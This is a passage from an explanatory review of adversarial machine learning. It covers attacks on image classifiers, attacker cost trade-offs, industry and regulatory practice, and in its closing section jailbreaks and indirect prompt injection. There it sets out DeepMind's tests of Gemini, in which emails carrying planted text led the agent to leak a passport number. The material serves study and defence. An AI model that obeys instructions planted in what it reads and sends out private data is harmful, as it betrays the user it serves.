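| l-infinity, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| l2, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| l-infinity 8 and l2 2,400 together | 76.5% | 80.0 | 50.8 |

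A developer who looked only at the l-infinity score would raise the budget from 4 to 16 and report a gain of 17 points, but the same change lowers the score against the unforeseen attacks by almost five points. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network fits one kind of distortion too closely. Some of the loss may reflect the fall in clean accuracy, since a model that makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures will make more on foggy ones. That can't explain all of it, because the l2 model loses nearly as much clean accuracy and has a much better score.

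They conclude that existing defences give "little robustness to unforeseen attacks". That is too harsh given their own results, in which training against small l-infinity changes triples the score from 14.0 to 42.3. L2 training helped substantially against every unforeseen attack except fog, even though snow and warping look nothing like an l2 perturbation. Still, a model that scores 50 has only half the accuracy it would have if trained against the right attack. Training against two attacks at once took twice the computation of l2 training and never beat the best l2 score by more than 0.2 points.

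AugMix takes less computation than adversarial training because it trains a network on random mixtures of ordinary image edits instead of attacks. It raised a standard network's score against unforeseen attacks from 13.2 to 23.2. Adversarial training raises that score much more, but AugMix also slightly improved accuracy on clean images.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that, for one simple two-class task, no method can make a single model robust to both faint noise and small shifts or rotations. Each input in this task is a grid with one highly informative value and many weakly informative ones. Faint noise on all the weak values adds up, so a model that resists it has to rely on the informative value. But a small shift or rotation can move that value to any of several positions and hide it among the others. To resist this, the model has to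 ignore those positions and rely on the remaining weak values, which leaves it vulnerable to the noise. Real photographs contain many clues that survive both kinds of change, so the proof does not show that this conflict is unavoidable for images.

The 2019 experiments used a medium-sized network, and larger ones may better resist attacks they weren't trained against. The billion-parameter ImageNet model from 2024 was trained only against l-infinity attacks, but it resisted l2 attacks better than earlier models did. An l2 attack still makes limited changes to pixel values, so this is weak evidence about warping or fog.

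### Attackers choose their inputs and try again

The best robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, 73.71%, is an average over images that the attacker didn't choose, with each image counted once. A real attacker may have several candidates and need only one to work. If each candidate fails with probability 0.7371, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.7371^10 ≈ 0.95

An attacker with three candidates already has a 60% chance of success. The model would need a robust accuracy of about 99.5% to keep an attacker with ten candidates below a 5% chance.

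The calculation assumes that the candidates are independent, like ten different pictures drawn at random from the test set. Ten attempts to alter the same picture are not independent. AutoAttack has already tried four attacks on each picture, and a picture that survived all four will probably survive a fifth. An attacker who has to get one particular photograph past the model therefore has a chance closer to 26% than 95%. With ten pictures of the same object, the chance is somewhere in between. The figure also counts any wrong answer as a success, but someone with a banned picture needs the model to answer "harmless".

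Limiting the number of attempts can help a great deal, but only if the attacker has to test inputs on the deployed system. A ban after three attempts would cut the attacker's chance of success from 95% to 60%. It would do nothing against an attacker with a copy of the model, who can test all ten candidates offline and submit one that succeeds. Gmail's file classifier had this weakness while its parameters were public.

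Some attackers don't need to alter their inputs. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs and waits for a mistake. The leading robust CIFAR-10 model is much more vulnerable to this attack than the best ordinary classifier. It misclassifies 6.32% of unaltered test images, so ten random ones have a 48% chance of producing at least one error. The chance is 5% for the ordinary classifier, which misclassifies 0.50%.

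Crude changes also work well when the attacker can keep trying. Gilmer and colleagues tested Madry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its l-infinity budget. They drew a line across each digit at a random angle and tried again until the network got the digit wrong, which took a median of six tries. When they let the attack change only background pixels, but by any amount, the network got every digit wrong, though people could still read them.

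Goodfellow disagreed with part of this argument in a subsection that carries his name. His co-authors held that a classifier with more errors should be easier to attack. He replied that the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them, and reuse them against other models. The one-step gradient attack causes an error on almost every image, which makes it far more useful to an attacker than rare mistakes scattered at random. He is right about attackers who can compute gradients. For those who can't, rare mistakes may be all there is to exploit, and a robust model's extra errors then give them more opportunities.

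Defenders can also respond between attempts, which a benchmark doesn't allow. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew all the system's components and parameters. They recommend that a system stop passing inputs to its models, and stop revealing the answers, once the same source has sent several wrong inputs. An attacker can get around this by spreading the attempts over many accounts, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the system controls who gets an account.

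### The model is one part of a system

Facebook's defences against spam show how much can surround a classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, describe four layers, and a spammer has to get past all of them:

1. **Automation.** Is a program doing this? This layer looks for bots and scripts, and it blocks attacks that send many queries in a short time.
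2. **Access.** Did the user obtain permission honestly? Posting requires an account, so this layer looks for fake accounts, hijacked accounts and stolen access tokens.
3. **Activity.** Does the account behave like a normal user's? The layer examines whom it contacts, what mix of actions it takes and how quickly.
4. **Application.** Is the content itself forbidden? Only here do the image and text classifiers that researchers usually attack, such as nudity detectors, come into play.

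The third layer works because spammers have to publish a great many posts to make money. Hardly anyone buys fake sunglasses from a spam post, so each post earns very little. A spammer who posted as rarely as an ordinary user would be hard to detect but would earn almost nothing.

When Facebook blocks a post, the spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible. Suppose the post was blocked because the account is new and suspicious. The spammer alters the picture, gets blocked again, and wrongly concludes that the alteration didn't fool the classifier. The layers also pass information to one another. For example, if the second layer flags an account with low confidence, the third may allow it fewer posts per hour. A separate step then determines whether to ban the user, remove the post, show a CAPTCHA, or wait. The same post can therefore get different responses on different days, for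 reasons outside the spammer's control. This makes it very hard for a query attack to learn what it needs from the responses.

A weak classifier can be useful behind three such layers, but those layers mainly stop attackers who work in bulk. Someone who wants to humiliate a former partner with one intimate picture can post it by hand from a genuine account that has behaved normally for years. Little about that post would trigger the first three layers, so stopping it depends almost entirely on the classifier and on people who report the picture. Apruzzese and colleagues give no figures for how much each layer stops, so we cannot say how much a more robust classifier would add.

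Flaws elsewhere in a system can also make a good model ineffective. When Evtimov and colleagues attacked the systems they had access to, the weakness was often in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to reject an invalid input, the next model received data it had never been trained to handle, and its odd behaviour gave the attacker clues about the system. Making each model more accurate doesn't fix such errors. In Gmail, similarly, a good PDF scanner couldn't catch a malicious PDF that the file classifier had sent to a different scanner.

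An attacker can succeed even when the model labels its input correctly. Many systems shrink a picture before classifying it, and Apruzzese and colleagues cite an attack by Xiao and colleagues that exploits this step. The attacker makes a picture that shows one thing at full size and something else after shrinking. The classifier correctly labels the small picture, so higher robust accuracy would not help.

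Adding layers of defence doesn't guarantee protection. The winning detector in the 2020 malware contest combined known signatures, machine learning and a check for attackers who queried it repeatedly, but the best attackers still evaded it every time. Most academic tests can't reveal such strengths or weaknesses. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found that only 20% included experiments on a real deployed system.

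### Comparing the attacker's cheapest routes

Since no system is perfectly secure, security engineers usually try to make attacks cost more than they are worth. Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to do the same. Of the papers they reviewed, 27% didn't mention costs. In their method, the defender first judges how likely an attack is by comparing what it would cost the attacker with what it would bring in. The defender then combines that likelihood with the damage to get the risk, and finally asks whether the risk justifies the price of a defence.

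Part of a robust model's price is its extra errors on ordinary inputs, so it matters how often attackers turn up. Goodfellow recommended choosing between models on this basis. Take the leading robust CIFAR-10 model, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, and the best ordinary one, with 99.50% clean accuracy and, presumably, a robust accuracy of about zero. If a share q of all inputs are attacks, the robust model makes fewer errors overall when

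0.7371q > (0.9950 − 0.9368)(1 − q)

which means when q is above about 7.3%. Compared with the ordinary WideResNet on RobustBench, which has 94.78% clean accuracy, the threshold is only 1.5%. Both figures assume that every error does equal harm and that attackers keep to the benchmark's budget. If a missed attack does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, far fewer attacks would justify the robust model. If attackers use other kinds of change, the case for it gets weaker.

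An invented example shows how to take those other kinds of change into account. A scammer posts adverts with banned pictures on an online marketplace and earns $3 for each one that gets past the image classifier. Each attempt uses up a $0.10 account. The scammer can add a faint perturbation, which takes $0.40 of work and succeeds half the time, or paste a border and some text over the picture, which takes $0.10 of work and succeeds a quarter of the time. Dividing the total cost of an attempt by its success rate gives $1.00 per successful advert for the perturbation and $0.80 for the border and text.

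The marketplace considers two defences. Adversarial training would cut the success rate of faint perturbations to 10% but leave that of crude edits unchanged. Phone checks would raise the cost of each account to $1.

| Cost per successful advert | No new defence | Adversarial training | Phone checks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint perturbation | $1.00 | $5.00 | $2.80 | $14.00 |
| Crude edit | $0.80 | $0.80 | $4.40 | $4.40 |
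| Cheapest route | $0.80 | $0.80 | $2.80 | $4.40 |

Adversarial training alone makes the perturbation five times as expensive, which would look excellent on a benchmark, but the scammer was already using crude edits and carries on as before. With phone checks alone, the scammer switches to perturbations and still makes $0.20 per advert. Only the two defences together raise the cost of the cheapest method above $3, which turns the scammer's small profit into a loss. Adversarial training therefore has no value here until the marketplace has closed off the easier method.

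In practice, finding the numbers is the hard part. Apruzzese and colleagues found that papers that measure costs often leave out the attacker's time and skill, and they suggest estimating these from the hours it takes to write the attack's code. The marketplace would also have to count its own losses, including the extra mistakes that an adversarially trained classifier would make on honest sellers' pictures. And the $4.40 would only deter people who are in it for the money, since someone with a grudge and one picture to post might pay a hundred times as much.

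## How do companies organise robustness research, and who uses the results?

To compare the easiest ways to get past its classifier, a company needs staff who understand both the classifier and its attackers. Most companies that use machine learning have no such staff. A few large technology companies do much of the research, alongside universities and government laboratories. These companies organise their research in at least five ways, which differ mainly in who chooses the problem. Who chooses it also affects how likely the results are to be used in a product.

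### Research groups that publish openly

Google Brain and DeepMind, which Google merged in 2023, let researchers choose most of their own problems. Success meant a paper at a leading conference or a better score on a public benchmark. This kind of work produced DeepMind's training with interval bounds and its 2020 lead on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

Product teams don't have to use such results, but other laboratories can build on them, as later teams did with DeepMind's use of synthetic images. One of those teams produced the leaderboard's top CIFAR-10 model. It works at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which has no consumer product to defend and is a US government laboratory best known for nuclear weapons research.

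### Tools that anyone can run

In 2018, IBM released the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free library of attacks and defences that lets developers test a model without rebuilding each attack from a paper. IBM's researchers and outside contributors choose what goes into it. Its users include elShehaby and Matrawy, who used it to attack network intrusion detectors in work they revised in 2026.

Tools for testing robustness only help a product if its engineers run them. In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft (2020) wanted companies to build these tools into the automatic checks that software goes through before release. They hoped this would catch problems without giving engineers an unfamiliar extra task. These checks would probably catch weaknesses to standard attacks but could still pass a model that masks its gradients.

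### Red teams and threat catalogues

A red team attacks its own company's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. The product determines what the team works on, and the team succeeds when it finds a weakness that the developers can fix.

*The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) describes lessons from one such exercise at Microsoft, where Anderson then worked. Researchers had written more than 2,300 papers on attacks and defences in six years, but the most important protection for machine learning systems was still ordinary access control, which limits who can reach the model and its data. Outside security products, he said, few people knew that models could be attacked, and protection was close to zero. This is one company's experience, but Evtimov and colleagues, some of them also at Microsoft, likewise found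 that the weakness was often in the ordinary code around the models.

Microsoft released Counterfit, one of its red team's tools, in 2021. It lets security staff run attacks from existing libraries, including IBM's, against their own company's models.

Security staff also need to know which attacks to expect. For ordinary software they can consult ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real intruders use, with advice on detecting each one. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains the catalogue. Kumar and colleagues asked for a similar one for attacks on machine learning. Later in 2020 Microsoft, MITRE and other organisations published a first version, which became MITRE's ATLAS.

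Kumar and colleagues took Microsoft's response to a 2001 computer worm as their precedent. The worm spread through the company's web server software because of an error in a single line of code. Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months to fix known flaws, then made security checks a routine part of development. Reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista. A similar routine for machine learning could fix missing logs and careless access rules, but it would do less for adversarial examples, because there is seldom a single faulty line to correct. Cylance's patch, for example, probably left attackers other features to manipulate.

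### Contests and state funding

The organisers of a contest set the problem and measure success by a score. Microsoft and CUJO AI ran the 2021 evasion contest with several partners. Entrants attacked detectors made for the contest, so the results could improve a product only if the organisers or the entrants, such as Kaspersky's team, applied at work what they had learned.

Governments can pay for work that is too slow or too general for one company. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme called GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) in 2019. The agency set the goals and paid some teams to develop defences and others to evaluate them. It judged the defences in military and civilian scenarios as well as on standard image sets. GARD also funded public tools, including extensions to IBM's toolbox and a testbed called Armory, which runs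 attacks and defences under the same conditions. In 2024 DARPA began handing results to other parts of the department. The results could therefore be used in military systems, though outsiders can't easily tell whether they have made any system safer.

### Research joined to a product team

The repair of Gmail's file classifier was the work most closely tied to a product, because the problem came from Gmail and most of the researchers had helped to build the classifier. In a paper on adversarial training, losing two percentage points of clean accuracy could be considered a success. This team had to consider the files that such a loss would misroute, so it chose a secret key instead of adversarial training.

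This arrangement also has drawbacks, because the result suits only one product and outsiders can't test the private model. Companies have little reason to describe their defences in public, so there may be many more unreported repairs like this one.

### Skills move with people and purchases

Researchers take their methods with them when they change employers. Anderson was chief scientist at the security company Endgame before he joined Microsoft. He then moved to Robust Intelligence, a company founded in 2019 that sold automated tests for machine-learning models. While there, he co-wrote *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Carlini left Google for the AI company Anthropic in 2025.

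Companies can also buy a whole team. The network equipment maker Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024 and launched a product called AI Defense a few months later. The product is largely for applications built on language models, so the purchase is stronger evidence of demand for AI security in general than of demand for classifiers that resist small perturbations.

### What practitioners know about attacks

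Kumar and colleagues interviewed a machine-learning developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. All the organisations said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business. Only five had a working knowledge of attacks on models, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Three of the 25 that gave a usable answer said they protected their machine-learning systems.

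One security analyst said their organisation's main threats were targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Many analysts built their models on free software from Google and Facebook and assumed it was already resistant to attack. Some organisations that rented models from a cloud provider expected the provider to deal with attacks. That is risky because the provider may not know what the customer uses the model for, and so can't judge what an attacker would gain.

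The team also asked which single attack would hurt each organisation most. Ten chose tampering with training data, six chose theft of the model, two chose adversarial examples, and none chose adversarial examples in the physical world. (The answers add up to 29, so at least one count is wrong.) Kumar and colleagues suspect that tampering came first because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages in 2016. Physical attacks may have ranked low because the organisations didn't make things like cars or drones.

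The sample left out start-ups, and most of the organisations were in the United States or Europe. Ten of the 28 worked in cybersecurity, so a typical company probably knew even less about attacks on models than those in the sample.

There is little sign that knowledge has spread much since, but the newest evidence is limited. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. They asked the eight who had worked with neural networks which attack on such networks they thought most likely. Five chose tampering with training data, and two chose altered inputs.

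The paper also reports that people with a background in security were more concerned about attacks, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. But one of the security results had a p-value of 0.035 and one of the machine learning results had a p-value of 0.056. These are just either side of the usual cut-off of 0.05, and with 12 people they aren't really different. In the academic half of the study, the team asked 15 students to try two hacking exercises it had written. This tested a way of teaching the subject, so it can't show whether universities and companies worry about different attacks.

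### Have practitioners seen attacks?

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever got around their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, which is 17.3%. The team then read their descriptions:

| What the 24 people described | Number |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Tampering with training data | 2 |
| A data breach | 6 |
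| Another attack not directly related to machine learning | 4 |
| Nothing clear enough to classify | 9 |

One of the three reports of evasion was about job seekers who flooded a recruitment system to find out what worked. The other two were about self-driving vehicles that misread images and planned dangerous paths, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The 139 people therefore reported only one fairly clear case of deliberate evasion.

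The true number in the sample is slightly higher. One participant, answering a question about attackers who want to learn what was in the training data, described users who posted comments with different wording to find out what triggered the abuse and spam filters, then shared what they had learned with other users. This is evasion by trial and error, much like the experiments with spam filters twenty years ago. The participant had reported it as the wrong type of attack, and others may have left out similar cases because they didn't recognise them as attacks on a model.

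The answers give a poor estimate of how common evasion is. Successful attacks can go unnoticed, which lowers the estimate. The researchers also recruited some participants through online groups, including one for users of IBM's toolbox, who probably pay more attention to attacks than most developers do. Participants could also misjudge what was dangerous. The survey included an invented threat, a pattern in the training data that would delete the finished model. Some participants rated it as highly relevant, though overall it was rated well below the real threats.

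Practitioners who dismissed evasion gave sensible reasons. Eleven said that attackers couldn't reach the inputs, ten that the attack made no sense for their application, and seven that nobody would have a motive. To attack one practitioner's podcast software, someone would have had to corrupt the same audio at several distributors. Organisations that had suffered an attack, or expected one, had more protective measures, while the size of the organisation made no significant difference.

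### How many systems could outsiders attack?

Practitioners can report who has access to their systems more reliably than whether someone has secretly evaded them. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI, and published the results in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024). Only 4.1% described a system that gave outsiders both the model itself and a way to submit inputs, as a white-box attack requires. The share whose systems gave outsiders what they would need for a black-box attack was 34.6%.

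The survey compared the number of queries that outsiders could send with the number that published black-box attacks need. About 19% of participants didn't answer the question about queries.

| Queries allowed | Share of participants | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
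| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| No limit | 15.6% | – |

The team concludes that researchers concentrate on a range of query counts that companies rarely allow. This overstates the mismatch, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows a million. At least 24% of the participants, including those with no query limit, had systems that would permit such an attack. Attacks that need fewer than 100 queries would still be more useful to study than their number suggests, since they would fit almost every system that accepts queries.

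The 4.1% is probably too low as a measure of white-box risk. Participants reported the access their companies meant to give, but attackers sometimes get more. Outsiders extracted both Cylance's model and NeuralHash from products on ordinary computers. Almost half of the participants (48.1%) also adapted a model that someone else had trained. If the original model is public, an attacker can download it and use it to build transfer attacks on the adapted version.

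### The case against robust models for most companies

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that robustness may not be worth building into a model if few outsiders can reach the model and even fewer have a reason to attack it. They published a revised version in 2025 at AIES, a conference on AI and ethics. Raff and Farris wrote from Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that works largely for the US government, and Benaroch from Syracuse University.

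They start with a break-even calculation like the earlier one for the leading CIFAR-10 model, but use it to find the largest loss of ordinary accuracy that a company should accept. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model does as well on attacked inputs as on ordinary ones. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

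z = A × p

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and one in every hundred inputs is an attack, a robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy and still be worth using. It must therefore be at least 94.05% accurate. According to Bunzel's comparison, the average robust CIFAR-10 model is 7.6 points less accurate than an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture, well over this limit.

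Raff and colleagues acknowledge that equal costs are unrealistic. A bank that lends to the wrong person by mistake may get its money back, whereas a fraudster will already have moved the money abroad. They say that the costs could differ by orders of magnitude but don't work out what follows. If an attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, their assumptions give

z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

The table shows the largest acceptable loss, in percentage points, for an ordinary model with 95% accuracy.

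| Share of inputs that are attacks | Attack costs the same as an error | 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 47.7 |

A bank that loses a hundred times as much from a fraud as from an ordinary mistake could accept a typical robust model even if only one application in a thousand were an attack. The formula overstates the benefit of robust models, because real ones do much worse under attack than on ordinary inputs. If the robust model stopped 74% of attacks, about the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the 8.6 points would fall to 7.4. The recommendation depends far more on k and p than on the mathematics, and most companies don't know either number.

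The cost of training also counts against robust models, but probably less than Raff and colleagues suggest. They say robust training can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as standard training. Bartoldson and colleagues measured about nine times as much for each training iteration, though robust models often also need more data and more iterations. A company can also spread the cost over every input the model will handle. For example, if a model classifies a billion inputs, an extra $1 million of training adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of each.

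### Cheaper protection

Raff and colleagues recommend that companies make access harder, for instance by requiring a credit card to open an account. They also suggest adding handwritten rules that an attacker can't easily get around, watching for customers who behave oddly, and retraining the model every few months so that old attacks stop working.

They also recommend that every company check a random sample of the model's answers by hand. This gives an upper limit on one of the numbers in the formula, the share of inputs that are successful attacks. If a company checks 3,000 random answers and finds no successful attack, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in a thousand. That rate could still justify a robust model if each successful attack costs the company a lot, and it could rise suddenly once somebody publishes a trick.

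Evidence from Gmail weakens the case for retraining. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded no more than 33% of the time. Nasr and colleagues found a similar success rate against a retrained copy of Gmail's classifier, but only when the attacker had a single substitute model. Retraining makes an attack more work, but someone with a good reason to attack can still do that work.

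To test their advice, Raff and colleagues reviewed eight incidents and demonstrations, most of them from ATLAS. Many were researchers' demonstrations of attacks that nobody had a reason to carry out for real. They concluded that in six of the eight, ordinary measures would have been enough or no defence was necessary. The most expensive case was a fraud against a Chinese government tax office, in which criminals used stolen photographs and faked video to get past face recognition and took $77 million with false invoices. A classifier that resisted faint perturbations would not have helped, because the criminals showed it a convincing face. Raff and colleagues suggest fingerprints, or registration in person followed by a cryptographic key.

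Their other two cases were a face-recognition company that left its code and data exposed online, and Cylance. They say that robust machine learning was one of the few workable remedies for Cylance's detector. Yet their risk table rates white-box evasion as "impractical", with a probability near zero, because an attacker who knows everything about a model must usually have broken into the company first. Skylight took Cylance's model from a product that anyone could buy. The table is a reasonable guide for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but wrong for one that ships the model to customers.

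### Systems that depend on one model

The argument depends on something other than the model being able to stop the attacker. An antivirus program on a home computer often has to decide alone whether to let a file run. Its maker can't limit queries, because an attacker can run the program on their own computer and test as many files as they like. A nudity detector may also have to decide alone when someone posts a single intimate picture by hand from a genuine account.

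In such cases the company does need a model that is hard to fool, but a high score against faint pixel changes may not be the right goal. A malware detector can resist padding like Skylight's if its developers design it so that extra content can never make a file look safer. The simplest way is to forbid negative weights. Each feature can then only raise the suspicion score or leave it unchanged, so an attacker has to remove suspicious parts of the program, which may break it. Raff helped to develop one such detector, and Microsoft said in 2019 that its Defender antivirus used models built on the same principle. This robustness research is used in a working product, but the method relies on knowledge of malware and would make no sense for photographs, where any pixel can be light or dark in any class.

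A proof may be worth the effort when the model is small and a mistake could kill people, as with the aircraft collision-avoidance networks in the verification competition. Attacks on aircraft are rare, but an error could do so much harm that even a tiny probability of attack justifies the work.

Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models go into other companies' products. They also expect that attacking the model will eventually become the easiest route left as companies close off the others, so they advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans. That is sound advice for most companies, but one that sells security software, or whose model has no other safeguard behind it, needs to work on robustness sooner.

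### The duty in the EU's AI Act

European law will soon limit companies' discretion over this decision. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to and limit the damage from attacks, explicitly including adversarial examples, which the Act describes as inputs designed to make a model err.

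The Act sets no perturbation budget, standard attack or minimum robust accuracy, and it doesn't require a robust model. Query limits, human checks and an incident plan could all count as measures, which fits the approach Raff and colleagues recommend. Because of the phrase "where appropriate", it is up to the provider to argue that the measures match the risk.

Companies do not have to comply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, there are now two start dates:

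- On 2 December 2027 the rules start to apply to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring.
- On 2 August 2028 they start to apply to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Few of the products that researchers have attacked fall under this duty. Spam filters and ordinary antivirus programs are not among the listed uses, and cars come mainly under separate vehicle-safety law. The duty would, however, normally cover a recruitment system like the one that job seekers flooded.

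Technical standards are supposed to turn the general duty into something a company can test. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the matching part of the Act. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

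The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from an Irish law firm, it covers quality management under Article 17, which is about a provider's internal procedures. The other standards were still in development, so companies had no harmonised standard to follow for adversarial examples. In November the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

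In the meantime, companies can use the security standard for AI that ETSI, another European standards body, published in January 2026. It covers deep neural networks and sets out 13 principles that run from a system's design to its retirement, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026). The standard can help a company organise the work, but it doesn't bring the legal presumption that a harmonised standard would.

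Whoever writes the standard for Article 15 will have to decide what counts as a good test. A minimum AutoAttack score would be easy to check, but a better standard would require the provider to state who might attack the system and what they could change, then test the whole system against those changes. A company could meet the minimum score and still accept a malicious file padded with text from a game. Requiring only that risks be documented would suit every kind of system, but wouldn't oblige a company to make any of them harder to attack. The fuller testing takes skilled staff, whom only six of the 28 organisations were ready to assign in 2020.

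## How much of this carries over to language models?

Stating who might attack a language model, and what they could change, is much harder than doing so for an image classifier. A language model reads text of almost any length and writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers also connect these models to tools that let them read someone's email or edit their calendar. Such a system, called an agent, can do damage that a wrong label can't.

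### What changes when the input is text

RobustBench can rank image classifiers because researchers agree on the limits placed on the attacker and on the right answers. Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2026), of Anthropic and ETH Zurich, argue in *Position* that there is no such agreement for language models, which makes their security problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. Carlini and Tramèr had previously broken many of the image defences.

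A limit on pixel changes only makes sense when there is an original picture to preserve. Someone who wants a chatbot to explain how to build a bomb has no original to preserve and can use any wording. Researchers call such an attempt a jailbreak. Some researchers even let the attacker retrain the model, which would make no sense for a classifier, since anyone could retrain one to be wrong. But a harmful output isn't a real success if the model only repeats dangerous text that the attacker typed in, because the attacker learns nothing new.

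Deciding whether an attack worked is also hard. Researchers usually use another language model to judge the answer, and some of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as harmful. If a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, both will miss the same harmful answers, and the defence will get a nearly perfect score. Human judges struggle too, because few people can tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. A fair test also has to measure usefulness, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score.

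Text also makes it harder to search for attacks. Words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixel values can, so the gradient is a poor guide to which replacement will help. This is a bigger obstacle than the number of possible inputs, since even a small image has about 10^3,780 permitted perturbations. Rando and colleagues describe automated searches over text as close to random search, and say that skilled people still find better attacks.

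*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) independently reached similar conclusions. This table follows the paper's comparison.

| | Earlier work, mostly on images | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the attacker | a budget under an agreed measure | usually none |
| Goal | the correct label | harmless answers, with no agreed definition of harm |
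| Automated attacks | generally reliable | weaker than skilled people |
| Access to the model | usually complete | often only through a company's online service |

Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to split the problem into parts they can measure. For example, some benchmarks combine copyright violations with other harms in one score. A developer may never have trained its model to avoid copying text, so a low score could reflect that choice rather than a weakness under attack. They would test each kind of harm separately, on open models that anyone can examine, and publish the results on shared leaderboards.

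Separate tests would make results easier to interpret. But without an attack on text as reliable as AutoAttack is on images, a leaderboard could rank models by how well they resist weak attacks.

### Has there been progress?

Rando and colleagues discuss four objections to their pessimism, including that the field only looks worse because it has moved from a toy problem to real security. They accept that studying messy real attacks is worthwhile when the harm is clear, but argue that researchers who can't solve a well-defined problem have little hope of solving a vague one. That doesn't quite follow, because a company can sometimes block an attack by changing the system around a model, even if nobody knows how to make the model itself robust.

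Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image errors, because a chatbot should never explain how to make explosives, whatever the context, while a classifier must still output the label "guacamole" for guacamole but never for a cat. Rando and colleagues reply that a chatbot can express the same knowledge in too many forms for anyone to check that it blocks them all.

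Some researchers think that enough layers of safeguards will make failures rare. One team agrees that layers protect users, but worries that outsiders can't properly test systems that are complicated and secret. Other researchers point out that new models are harder to attack than old ones. The team replies that the average attack may fail more often, but the worst case has barely improved.

Prompt injection is a good place to examine this last dispute because success is easier to define: an evaluator can check whether the agent took a specific action, such as sending private data. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into material that a model reads, so that the model does what the attacker wants instead of what its user asked. The attack is indirect if the instructions are hidden in something like an email or a web page. It works because the model receives the user's request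 and the outside material as one stream of text, and doesn't reliably separate what it should obey from what it should only read.

### How Google DeepMind tested Gemini

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, started from a precise threat model. The attacker can send the user an email or share a calendar event, but doesn't control the user's request or know the private data in the conversation. The attacker can query Gemini beforehand and see its answers. The goal is to make Gemini pass on the private data, such as a passport number, through one of its tools. In symbols, the attacker looks for

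max over a of the average over (u, d) of S(a, u, d)

Here a is the attacker's text, u the user's request, d the private data, and S is 1 if Gemini sends the data and 0 if it doesn't. Like the inner problem in adversarial training, this is a search for the worst input, but it has no ε. The search is difficult because one text has to work on many users whose conversations the attacker has never seen.

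The team created 2,000 artificial conversations for each scenario, developed attacks on some and measured their success on others. It used three automated search methods. TAP and Actor Critic produce ordinary language, while Beam Search produces random-looking text. In every scenario, at least one method succeeded more than 70% of the time against a version of Gemini 2.0 without defences. An effective attack cost less than $10 to develop.

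DeepMind added a form of adversarial training for Gemini 2.5. It inserted successful attacks into varied conversations, paired each conversation with a response that carried out the user's request and ignored the attacker's, and trained the model on the pairs. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table shows how often attacks developed against each model obtained a passport number.

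| Tool and search method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
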